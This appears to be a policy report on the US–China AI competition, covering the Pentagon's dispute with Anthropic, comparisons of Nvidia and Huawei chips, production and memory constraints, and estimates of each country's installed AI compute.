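Anthropic said in 2024 that it was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it was one of four American companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The relationship broke down in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It considered current models too unreliable for such weapons.

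The government's case, a Pentagon official told CNN, was that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use (Gold, *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*, 2026). On 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

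The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war. A memo of 6 March ordered commanders to remove it within 180 days but allowed exemptions for critical missions with no workable alternative (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). Later that month the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic tools in use against Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. It also dropped the phrase "an unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense (2026).

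On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that as late as the end of September the department was still using Claude for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and several described Claude as part of Maven. On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude. These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless Maven had new models and some users kept the old one.

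That announcement came 220 days, or a little over seven months, after Hegseth's order. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play". The delay was about as long as the US lead over China estimated by the research group Epoch AI, according to The Cipher Brief. The comparison is loose because the Pentagon was also fighting a war and dealing with a lawsuit, and an office that dislikes an order can be slow to carry it out.

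On a more optimistic reading, the case suggests that the country can lose the use of one company's models and still be ahead if several American companies are close to the frontier. The Pentagon had signed up eight other AI companies by May, so it lost one supplier and kept its access to frontier models. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael says that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He also says that relying on one model was a mistake, since any developer can fall behind.

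But the Pentagon did not use these models well, even though it had access to several good ones. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the military's own AI service, had recently added ChatGPT and Grok, but the official could not build agents with it or give it access to an email inbox. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, but it points to a gap between American technology and American use of it. The cause seems to be the surrounding systems at least as much as the model.

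In practice, the ban never covered the whole government. Breaking Defense reported in June that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos, and that NSPM-11's exceptions would allow it. Anthropic says civilian federal agencies' use of Claude grew about twentyfold in a year (Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*). When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he answered "not for sort of war activities", which is narrower than the October statement (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

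Courts have split on whether a company's limits on use are a security risk. In August, a federal judge in California found that one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that standard, any company that trains a model could be a risk, which makes it awkward for a national lead to depend on private products. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

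### Whether a lead of months compounds

The fourth premise has two versions. In the first, AI helps to build better AI, so whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that as models improve, they do more of the coding, analysis of training runs and design work, and each generation could speed up the next. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* reports that he proposed slowing this process by having companies wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor.

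Faster AI progress can widen the gap in ability between American and Chinese models without lengthening the American lead in months. Suppose China makes the same progress as the United States, six months later. If ability doubles every year, the American model is 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as able as the Chinese one. If AI research speeds up until ability doubles every three months, the same six-month lead makes the American model 2^(6/3), or 4, times as able.

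So faster research can make a short lead more valuable without making it longer. The lead grows only if the leader passes through each stage faster than the follower later does. That could happen if the leader has more chips to run AI researchers on, or if it keeps its best models for its own use. But the follower knows which methods worked, can hire people who used them, and can distill the leader's models, learning more from them as they improve.

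The clearest evidence of compounding would be a lag that grows when measured in months. The published figures don't show that. DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind when it released its V4 model, The Cipher Brief cites an Epoch AI figure of about seven months, and Amodei gave a range of six to twelve months in November. These figures measure different things, so the increase from one to the next is not a trend.

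American companies offer a rough test of whether leads compound. They all use AI in their research, so if leads already compounded strongly, one company should be pulling away, but Amodei says the leading ones are only a few months apart. The test is weak because these companies have similar chips and hire one another's staff, and because the feedback may only now be becoming strong. The argument that leads compound is plausible in theory, but there is little evidence for it so far.

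In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety, and called this a real concession given how close the competition is. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months. The country gives up less than Anthropic does, because other American companies can carry on in the meantime. Still, the delay is hard to reconcile with the claim that every week is decisive.

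In the second version, a single capability gives the leader a decisive advantage before the rival has it. The standard example is finding software flaws, and Mythos comes closest to a real case. In May 2026 Michael called it "a separate national security moment". By early June Anthropic was extending early access for defenders to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including water and healthcare providers. OpenAI had by then released a model with strong cyber skills, so Anthropic was the only company with such a model for a couple of months at most.

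A short lead of this kind has lasting value only if someone uses it in time. The defensive case is good, within the limits on repair that Lohn described to Congress, because a flaw that a water company repairs stays repaired. The offensive case is harder to make, because turning a few months' advantage into a permanent one would require the United States to damage Chinese systems or steal from them before China caught up, and Beijing might treat that as an act of war.

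### The cost of keeping the lead

For the fifth premise, Chhabra argued that China already matches or beats the United States in electricity and talent, but is held back by a lack of compute. He concluded that access to advanced chips and the machines that make them is the most important factor Washington can control. He thought controls on the machines would stay effective longer, because finished chips can be smuggled or stockpiled, while a whole set of factory equipment is very hard to copy. He responded to the objection that the controls leak by asking where the competition would stand without them.

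It is fair to ask where China would be without the controls, but supporters can use that question to defend them whatever happens. If China falls behind, they can say the controls worked, and if it catches up, they can say it would have done so sooner without them. Supporters would make a better case by predicting how far behind China should be after a given number of years. The harms are easier to observe, and include lost sales, retaliation, and the encouragement a ban gives Chinese suppliers.

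Some of this harm falls on American companies. On 12 June 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them on 30 June. Harris and Cho list these controls and the Pentagon's ban among the actions that have raised concern about discouraging American innovation. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, said that treating companies like Anthropic as supply-chain risks was "a strategic gift to Beijing".

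Michael would answer that a model is no use to the military if its maker forbids the military's main business. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who supplies the department if not weapons developers. This is a serious point about the purpose of a lead, but it also means that policy to preserve the lead now includes disciplining one of the companies that produce it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, has asked how the country benefits from losing that company's talent and technology.

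The measures can also conflict. Ding's theory and the first part of NSPM-11 both favour getting models to as many users as possible, but protecting models against distillation requires limiting access, because any customer might be distilling the model. Anthropic's rule against Chinese-owned customers is a compromise, and it depends on the company finding out who its customers really are.

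## The lead in AI chips

A lead in AI chips can consist of faster chips, more chips, a better manufacturing process, better memory, or software that gets more work out of the same hardware. At the end of 2026, American companies and their suppliers are ahead in all five. Epoch AI's detailed public comparison covers only Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia's newest chip does more than 17 times as much arithmetic per second as Huawei's, and Nvidia makes about four times as many chips. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, fits about twice as many transistors in the same area as SMIC, which makes Huawei's. Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is two generations behind. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's software years behind but gives no exact figure.

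### Total processing performance

The US Commerce Department rewrote its main control on AI chips in October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The measure includes bit length because a chip can trade accuracy for speed. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, but the chip processes shorter numbers faster. Engineers call the 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats FP16, FP8 and FP4. Multiplying by bit length makes it harder to overstate a chip's performance by quoting its speed on the shortest numbers. If the formats give different results, the highest result counts.

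The H200 has the same processor as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but better memory. Nvidia (2023) lists the H200's FP8 speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second, and states in a footnote that this figure assumes sparsity. That means the developer has set half of the weights to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. TPP counts dense arithmetic, in which the chip skips nothing, so the speed to use is half the listed figure, or 1,979 trillion.

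In his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Huawei's Eric Xu said the Ascend 950DT runs at 1 petaflop, or 1,000 trillion operations a second, in FP8 and 2 petaflops in FP4.

H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Ascend 950DT: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

The H200 is therefore about twice as powerful as the 950DT. Xu did not say whether Huawei's figures were dense. Epoch AI treats them as dense, but if they were not, the 950DT's TPP would be only 4,000.

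TPP doesn't measure memory. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory and the 950DT can read 4, but the 950DT has slightly more memory, at 144 gigabytes to the H200's 141. For work that depends mostly on memory, the two chips are much closer than they are in TPP.

### The Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin

Nvidia's best chip is now Rubin, not the H200. Rubin went on sale in the second half of 2026, around the time Huawei planned to release the 950DT. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* lists Rubin at 35 to 50 petaflops in FP4, with memory bandwidth of 19 to 22 terabytes a second, compared with 2 petaflops and 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT.

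Most of this spread comes from Nvidia's specifications. The figure of 50 petaflops assumes sparsity, so the dense figure of 35 is the fairer comparison with Huawei's 2. Nvidia now lists bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported that the company had promised 22 in January. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected the first shipments to have closer to 20 because memory makers were struggling to reach the speeds Nvidia had asked for.

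| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, Rubin with sparsity (petaflops) | 2 | 50 | 25 |
| FP4, dense (petaflops) | 2 | 35 | 17.5 |
| FP8, dense (petaflops) | 1 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| TPP | 8,000 | 140,000 | 17.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 | 2 |
| Link to other chips (terabytes a second) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Nvidia's advantage ranges from 1.5-fold to 25-fold, and all the figures come from the chipmakers. The advantage would also be below 25-fold in FP16, where Nvidia lists only 4 petaflops for Rubin. Xu gave no FP16 figure for the 950DT, but if its FP16 speed is half its FP8 speed, as is common, Rubin would be 8 times as fast.

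Which ratio matters depends on the work. A model with 100 billion weights stored as 4-bit numbers fills 50 gigabytes. If the model uses every weight, the chip has to read all 50 gigabytes to write one token for one user. The 950DT can do that 80 times a second and Rubin 384 times, so Rubin is 4.8 times as fast, and its much larger advantage in arithmetic does not help. In practice, companies process many users' requests together, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them and arithmetic starts to matter. It matters most in training and in reading long prompts, when the chip can process thousands of tokens at once.

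Epoch AI compared the performance per dollar of Huawei's 950DT and the B300, Nvidia's best chip before Rubin, assuming that the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000. The B300 delivered 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, but the two were level on memory bandwidth per dollar. The $20,000 figure is a guess, and Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent because components were scarce. If the price was $20,000 before the increase, the 950DT would also offer less memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

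Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 Rubin chips. Xu announced that Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD would link up to 8,192 of its 950DT chips and have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's system. The published figures give a similar ratio of 6.5, with 8,192 petaflops in FP8 for the SuperPoD and 1,260 for Nvidia's rack. But the SuperPoD uses 114 times as many chips and fills 160 cabinets, so one Nvidia rack does about 25 times as much arithmetic as one Huawei cabinet.

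Every chip in Nvidia's rack can send data to every other at full speed. Huawei's system cannot do this across 8,192 chips, according to Epoch AI, so its performance depends heavily on whether the software can assign work so that chips that need to communicate are close together. The full-size system may also be rare. The system Huawei showed in July 2026 had only 1,024 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*.

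### Yearly output

To compare production, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the power of each, using the H100 as the unit. These are its central estimates for 2026, and the middle row follows from the other two:

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| Average power of a chip, in H100s | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Output, in H100s | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 |

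Nvidia's average chip is much less powerful than a Rubin, which equals almost nine H100s, because many of the chips Nvidia made in 2026 are from the older Blackwell generation. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and would be only 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei. The estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips matches the number the Wall Street Journal reported the company expected to ship.

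Comparing the two countries takes more guesswork than comparing the two companies. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing output at about 80 per cent, which implies a Chinese total equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The American total must be above Nvidia's 23 million, since Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52 per cent of the world's HBM. If the rest went into American-designed chips with as much computing power per gigabyte of memory, the American total would be about 44 million. On these crude assumptions, American designers' output is roughly 20 to 40 times China's.

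Even the Chinese figure includes a lot of foreign technology. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips are older Ascend 910Cs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. A teardown of the 910C found a processor from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Only about 240,000 of the year's chips contain Chinese HBM.

### What holds China back

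Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines on a chip. ASML's best machines, which SMIC cannot buy, use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC's older machines use 193 nanometres, so it prints a single layer in several passes to get small features. Each extra pass takes time and adds another chance of error.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process used for Rubin fits about 224 million. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC can get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade. (The name refers to a generation of manufacturing process, and no part of the chip has to be 5 nanometres wide.) Huawei's Xu likewise told customers that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

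A less mature process also has a lower yield, the share of chips that work. Defects land more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to catch one:

yield ≈ e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimetre phone processor has a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre processor would have a yield of 12 per cent.

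This probably explains Huawei's odd decision to use smaller pieces of silicon in the Ascend 950. Each is about 400 square millimetres, whereas the 910C has two of about 665. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. More of the smaller pieces also fit on a disc, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many working ones per disc. SMIC's real yields are not public, but Huawei clearly gave up size, which would have made each chip faster, to get more chips.

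For now, memory is the tighter limit on Chinese production of AI chips. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

Huawei has responded by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950DT, for training and for generating answers, gets the scarce HBM. The 950PR, for reading prompts, uses memory with a bandwidth of only 1.6 terabytes a second. Xu called this memory Huawei's own low-cost HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the memory in phones, because a purported picture of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM.

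Nvidia produces about 200 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei does using Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI attributes this gap to two factors: Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power (73 × 2.7 ≈ 200). By 2028 these factors should be 11 and 9, reducing the overall gap to about 100 times. Chinese memory production would be catching up faster than Huawei's processors were falling behind.

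That 1 per cent probably underestimates what Huawei will make, because it leaves out chips without HBM, which account for half of Huawei's production in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans that it would keep using slower memory. But the plans Huawei published in September 2026 include the Ascend 960PR, whose memory is a quarter as fast as the related 960DT's. By Epoch AI's method, a million 960PRs would add the equivalent of about a million H100s and raise the figure to 2 per cent.

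More HBM would not close the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

### The 2026 shortage

American companies are also short of chips. In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* that chips had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new AI computing power. One sign was that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although chips normally get cheaper as they age.

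In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said demand for its advanced chips was about three times what the company could produce. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make Nvidia's Rubin and Google's latest AI chip, have run at or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company put off maintenance. A new factory takes two to four years to build.

Chipmakers' caution is a major cause of the shortage. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the boom. Memory companies had seen many competitors go bankrupt after building too much capacity. Each gigabyte of HBM also takes three to four times as much silicon as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and computers. Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia may cut the memory of its next flagship, Rubin Ultra, from 1 terabyte to as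 little as 192 gigabytes.

Packaging, which joins the processor and its high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, was the main bottleneck in 2023. The bottleneck had eased by 2026 but not disappeared. According to CNAS, analysts reportedly lowered their forecast for Google's 2026 production from four million AI chips to three million because of a lack of packaging capacity.

It is uncertain how long the shortage will last. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to meet demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix said the memory shortage could continue until 2030. The shortage limits how quickly the American lead can grow, but it doesn't directly help China much, because Huawei cannot buy the capacity that American companies are competing for. In March 2026, when H200 sales to China stalled, Nvidia switched the TSMC capacity it had reserved for those sales from the H200 to Rubin chips.

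### Factories in allied countries

The American lead in AI chips is largely in design. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and American designers have no good alternative. Micron is the only American company among the main memory suppliers. Before Nvidia released its Rubin chip, SemiAnalysis judged that Micron had effectively no chance of supplying the chip's high-bandwidth memory. If that was right, the most powerful American chip gets its processor from Taiwan and its high-bandwidth memory from South Korea.

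Japan and the Netherlands matter because they make machines used to produce chips. The Dutch company ASML is the best known, but others supply later stages of production. Epoch AI's list of companies with important tools for stacking chips includes two Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron for etching and DISCO for thinning and cutting silicon. It also includes the Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond one piece of silicon to another. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are on the list too, so no single country could equip a modern factory alone.

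Foreign companies may be free to sell equipment that American companies cannot, which weakens American control. Epoch AI notes that export controls cover Lam's machines for etching the vertical connections in stacked chips but not Tokyo Electron's. Besi's bonding machines are also free of controls, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

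Manufacturing in the United States has so far reduced reliance on Asian factories only a little. By May 2026, TSMC's first factory in Arizona was making 4-nanometre chips, and the company planned five more there as part of a $165 billion investment. American customers had booked all of the fourth factory's capacity before construction began. But Nvidia's best chip, Rubin, needs a 3-nanometre process, so the first factory could not have replaced Taiwan as its source. Even AI processors made in Arizona need HBM, most of which comes from South Korea.

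### Huawei's roadmap

On 17 September 2026 Huawei moved up the schedule for its next chips. Its *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) schedules the Ascend 960DT for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR for the third quarter. Tom's Hardware reported the speeds below from the event, and the TPP is calculated from them.

| Chip | Planned release | FP8 (petaflops) | FP4 (petaflops) | TPP |
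|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 16,000 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 32,000 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 56,000 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 112,000 |

If Huawei keeps to this schedule, the 960DT will match the H100's TPP more than four years after Nvidia started shipping the H100. The 980, due in 2029, will still fall short of Rubin's TPP of 140,000. This is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast, made before the announcement, that Huawei would stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

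Nvidia's speed advantage over Huawei could shrink even if Huawei's delay in matching its chips does not. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra in 2028 and puts its FP4 speed at 38 petaflops, with a range from Rubin's speed to twice Rubin's speed. Huawei's Ascend 970 is due the same year with 14 petaflops. At Epoch's central estimate, Nvidia's chip would be about 2.7 times as fast in FP4, compared with 17.5 times now.

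Huawei's roadmap is limited evidence of its progress. Nvidia also plans to release a stronger generation, Feynman, in 2028. Most of Huawei's extra speed is in FP4, which is mainly useful for running models, and its FP8 target for the 970 has fallen from 4 petaflops to 3.6. A roadmap also doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make, and Huawei acknowledged at the same event that it could not meet demand within China. However, TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported plans to rent out Ascend 950 clusters abroad from 30 November.

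For the longer term, Huawei is counting on stacking layers of transistors to fit more of them above the same area, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this first on phone chips, which are easier to stack because they are small and stay fairly cool, and it reports a 54 per cent gain in density. The first Ascend chip with stacked layers is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its processors in 2028, using a much denser process.

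### CANN and DeepSeek

A chip's specifications give only its top speed. Software determines how much of that speed a developer gets, by dividing the work among chips and keeping them supplied with data. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. That nearly fivefold difference is as large as some of the differences between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's.

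Nvidia's software platform is CUDA, and Huawei's counterpart is CANN, which dates from 2018. AI companies have used CUDA heavily for years and reported problems, so Nvidia has had far more chances than Huawei to fix its software. Huawei hopes Chinese developers will do the same for CANN. It promised to make most of CANN open source by the end of 2025, and it redesigned the Ascend 950 so that programming it is more like programming an Nvidia chip. By September 2026, according to Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), outsiders made up 61 per cent of CANN's developers, and more than 5,200 developers were active each month.

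DeepSeek is the best-known test of whether this is working. The company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. It got further with V4, released in April 2026. It optimised that model to run on Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that US officials believe DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 does not name the chips it used, though its report on the previous model, V3, did. DeepSeek admitted that it did not have enough chips to offer the larger version of V4 to most customers.

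DeepSeek has since moved to rely more on Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that it is moving its software libraries from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN, and according to Inc. Russia it plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. In dense FP8 arithmetic, though, 160,000 950DTs equal only about 9,100 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, a third of the 27,500 in a single project Nvidia is working on in Japan.

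Huawei said in September that tests of the 950DT had gone well and that it expected many Chinese developers to start training models on it in 2027. A leading model trained entirely on those chips would be much better evidence of catching up than V4, which mainly shows that Ascend chips can run a trained model.

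## The lead in computing power

Malaysia designs no leading AI chip, but data centres in its southern state of Johor hold the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A country's installed compute, meaning the AI chips it has in place, depends on what it can buy, rent or smuggle as well as what it can make. China therefore trails by less in installed compute than in chip production, where American designers are roughly 20 to 40 times ahead.

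Counting chips alone would overstate China's computing power. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts China's share of the AI chips supplied worldwide between 2022 and mid-2026 at 18 per cent, but its share of their computing power at less than 10 per cent. Researchers therefore measure computing power in H100 equivalents, comparing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's.

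### Location, owner and user

Suppose Oracle, an American company, puts 100,000 Nvidia chips in its data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam and leases them to Tencent. (Oracle reportedly had a five-year lease of this size with Tencent, and cancelled it in early November 2026 after US officials objected.) The chips add to Indonesia's compute if the count goes by location, to America's if it goes by owner and to China's if it goes by user. Other arrangements give other results:

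| | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's chips in Indonesia, leased to Tencent | Indonesia | United States | China |
| ByteDance's own chips in Malaysia | Malaysia | China | China |
| An American company's chips in Virginia, rented by a Chinese firm | United States | United States | China |
| Smuggled chips in a Chinese data centre | China | China | China |

About seven times as much AI computing power is located in the United States as in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI based these figures on customs records and domestic production figures, but customs records can disagree badly. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of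 exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling.

China's share is even smaller when measured by who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It puts Google's share alone at about 25 per cent, or the equivalent of 5 million H100s, which implies a world total of about 20 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million. With either total, Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 1 million H100s.

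For the ownership count, Epoch AI uses financial reports, capital spending and analysts' research to estimate each designer's sales and divide the chips among buyers. These estimates have wide margins of error. The range for the chips Google designs itself is the equivalent of 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100s, and that 1.4 million spread is larger than the count's total for China.

The count also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding them would raise China's share from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent (7 to 13 per cent across that range).

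Counting compute by user rather than by owner matters for American companies too. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest AI developers in the world, rent almost all their compute and own next to none. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the compute available to Chinese users in October 2026 at 4.6 million H100s, of which 1 million were rented abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate for November was similar, with about 1.2 million rented, or roughly a fifth of the total. About a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models was rented.

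In April ChinaTalk had arrived at a total of only 2.7 million. A colleague then tried to check that number from the demand side, without having seen it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that serving all of China's AI users takes 237,000 H100s running continuously. If serving chips work 55 per cent of the time, China needs 431,000 of them. Another 128,000 for training brings the total to about 559,000. The last step assumes that only 20 per cent of all installed chips are working at any moment:

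559,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The demand-side estimate's match with 2.7 million is weak evidence, because the 20 per cent is close to a guess. The analysis itself allows for anything from 10 per cent, which would give 5.6 million, to 30 per cent, which would give 1.9 million. The estimate would therefore have fitted the later figure of 4.6 million too.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite images offer a check that depends less on sales figures. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, published on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100s' worth of compute, 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies somewhat over 1.1 million H100s for Colossus 2, about as much compute as all Chinese companies together owned ten months earlier, by Epoch AI's count.

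Because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, a site's power capacity can be estimated from its cooling equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units on satellite images, then calculated how much heat they could remove. The result was 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of which were running. This falls between the two figures used as cross-checks, the 304 megawatts that the site's electrical substation can supply and the 230 megawatts that its backup generators can.

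Epoch AI checks whether a building is in use by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and coloured smears where fans are turning. In March 2026 it judged that Building 4 was not yet fully running, because there was no vapour and a crane still stood over the roof, but by May the fans were turning.

Nobody can see from above which chips are inside, so Epoch AI inferred them from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. It estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each counted as roughly three-quarters of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Inferring the chips from sales seems the weakest step, because a building with the same cooling could hold newer chips or half-empty racks.

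Horinger grew from 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch AI expects it to reach 104,000 around the end of December, when another building should open, and 141,000 in early 2028. For the last building, Epoch AI started from a reported capacity of 100,000 Ascend 950 chips and assumed that Huawei would fill only 76 per cent of it, the reported occupancy rate for racks in the area.

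Colossus 2's lead over Horinger comes partly from its chips and partly from its size. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same electricity. If that ratio holds for these two sites, Colossus 2 has 14 times as much compute because its chips are 2.5 times as efficient and it uses 5 to 6 times as much electricity. Horinger would then have only 40 per cent of Colossus 2's compute even if both sites used the same amount of electricity.

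Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another data centre in Inner Mongolia, larger than Horinger and possibly used by ByteDance. It has 123,000 H100s, or about 11 per cent of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. A country's largest site is a poor guide to its total computing power, since the country could have many medium-sized ones. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on large clusters as lower bounds, because China discloses so little.

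### Studies that put China ahead

By some published figures, China has more AI compute than the United States. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, October 2025), a simulation of the two economies, gives China 39 per cent of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31 per cent. These figures come from a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and are not used in the simulation.

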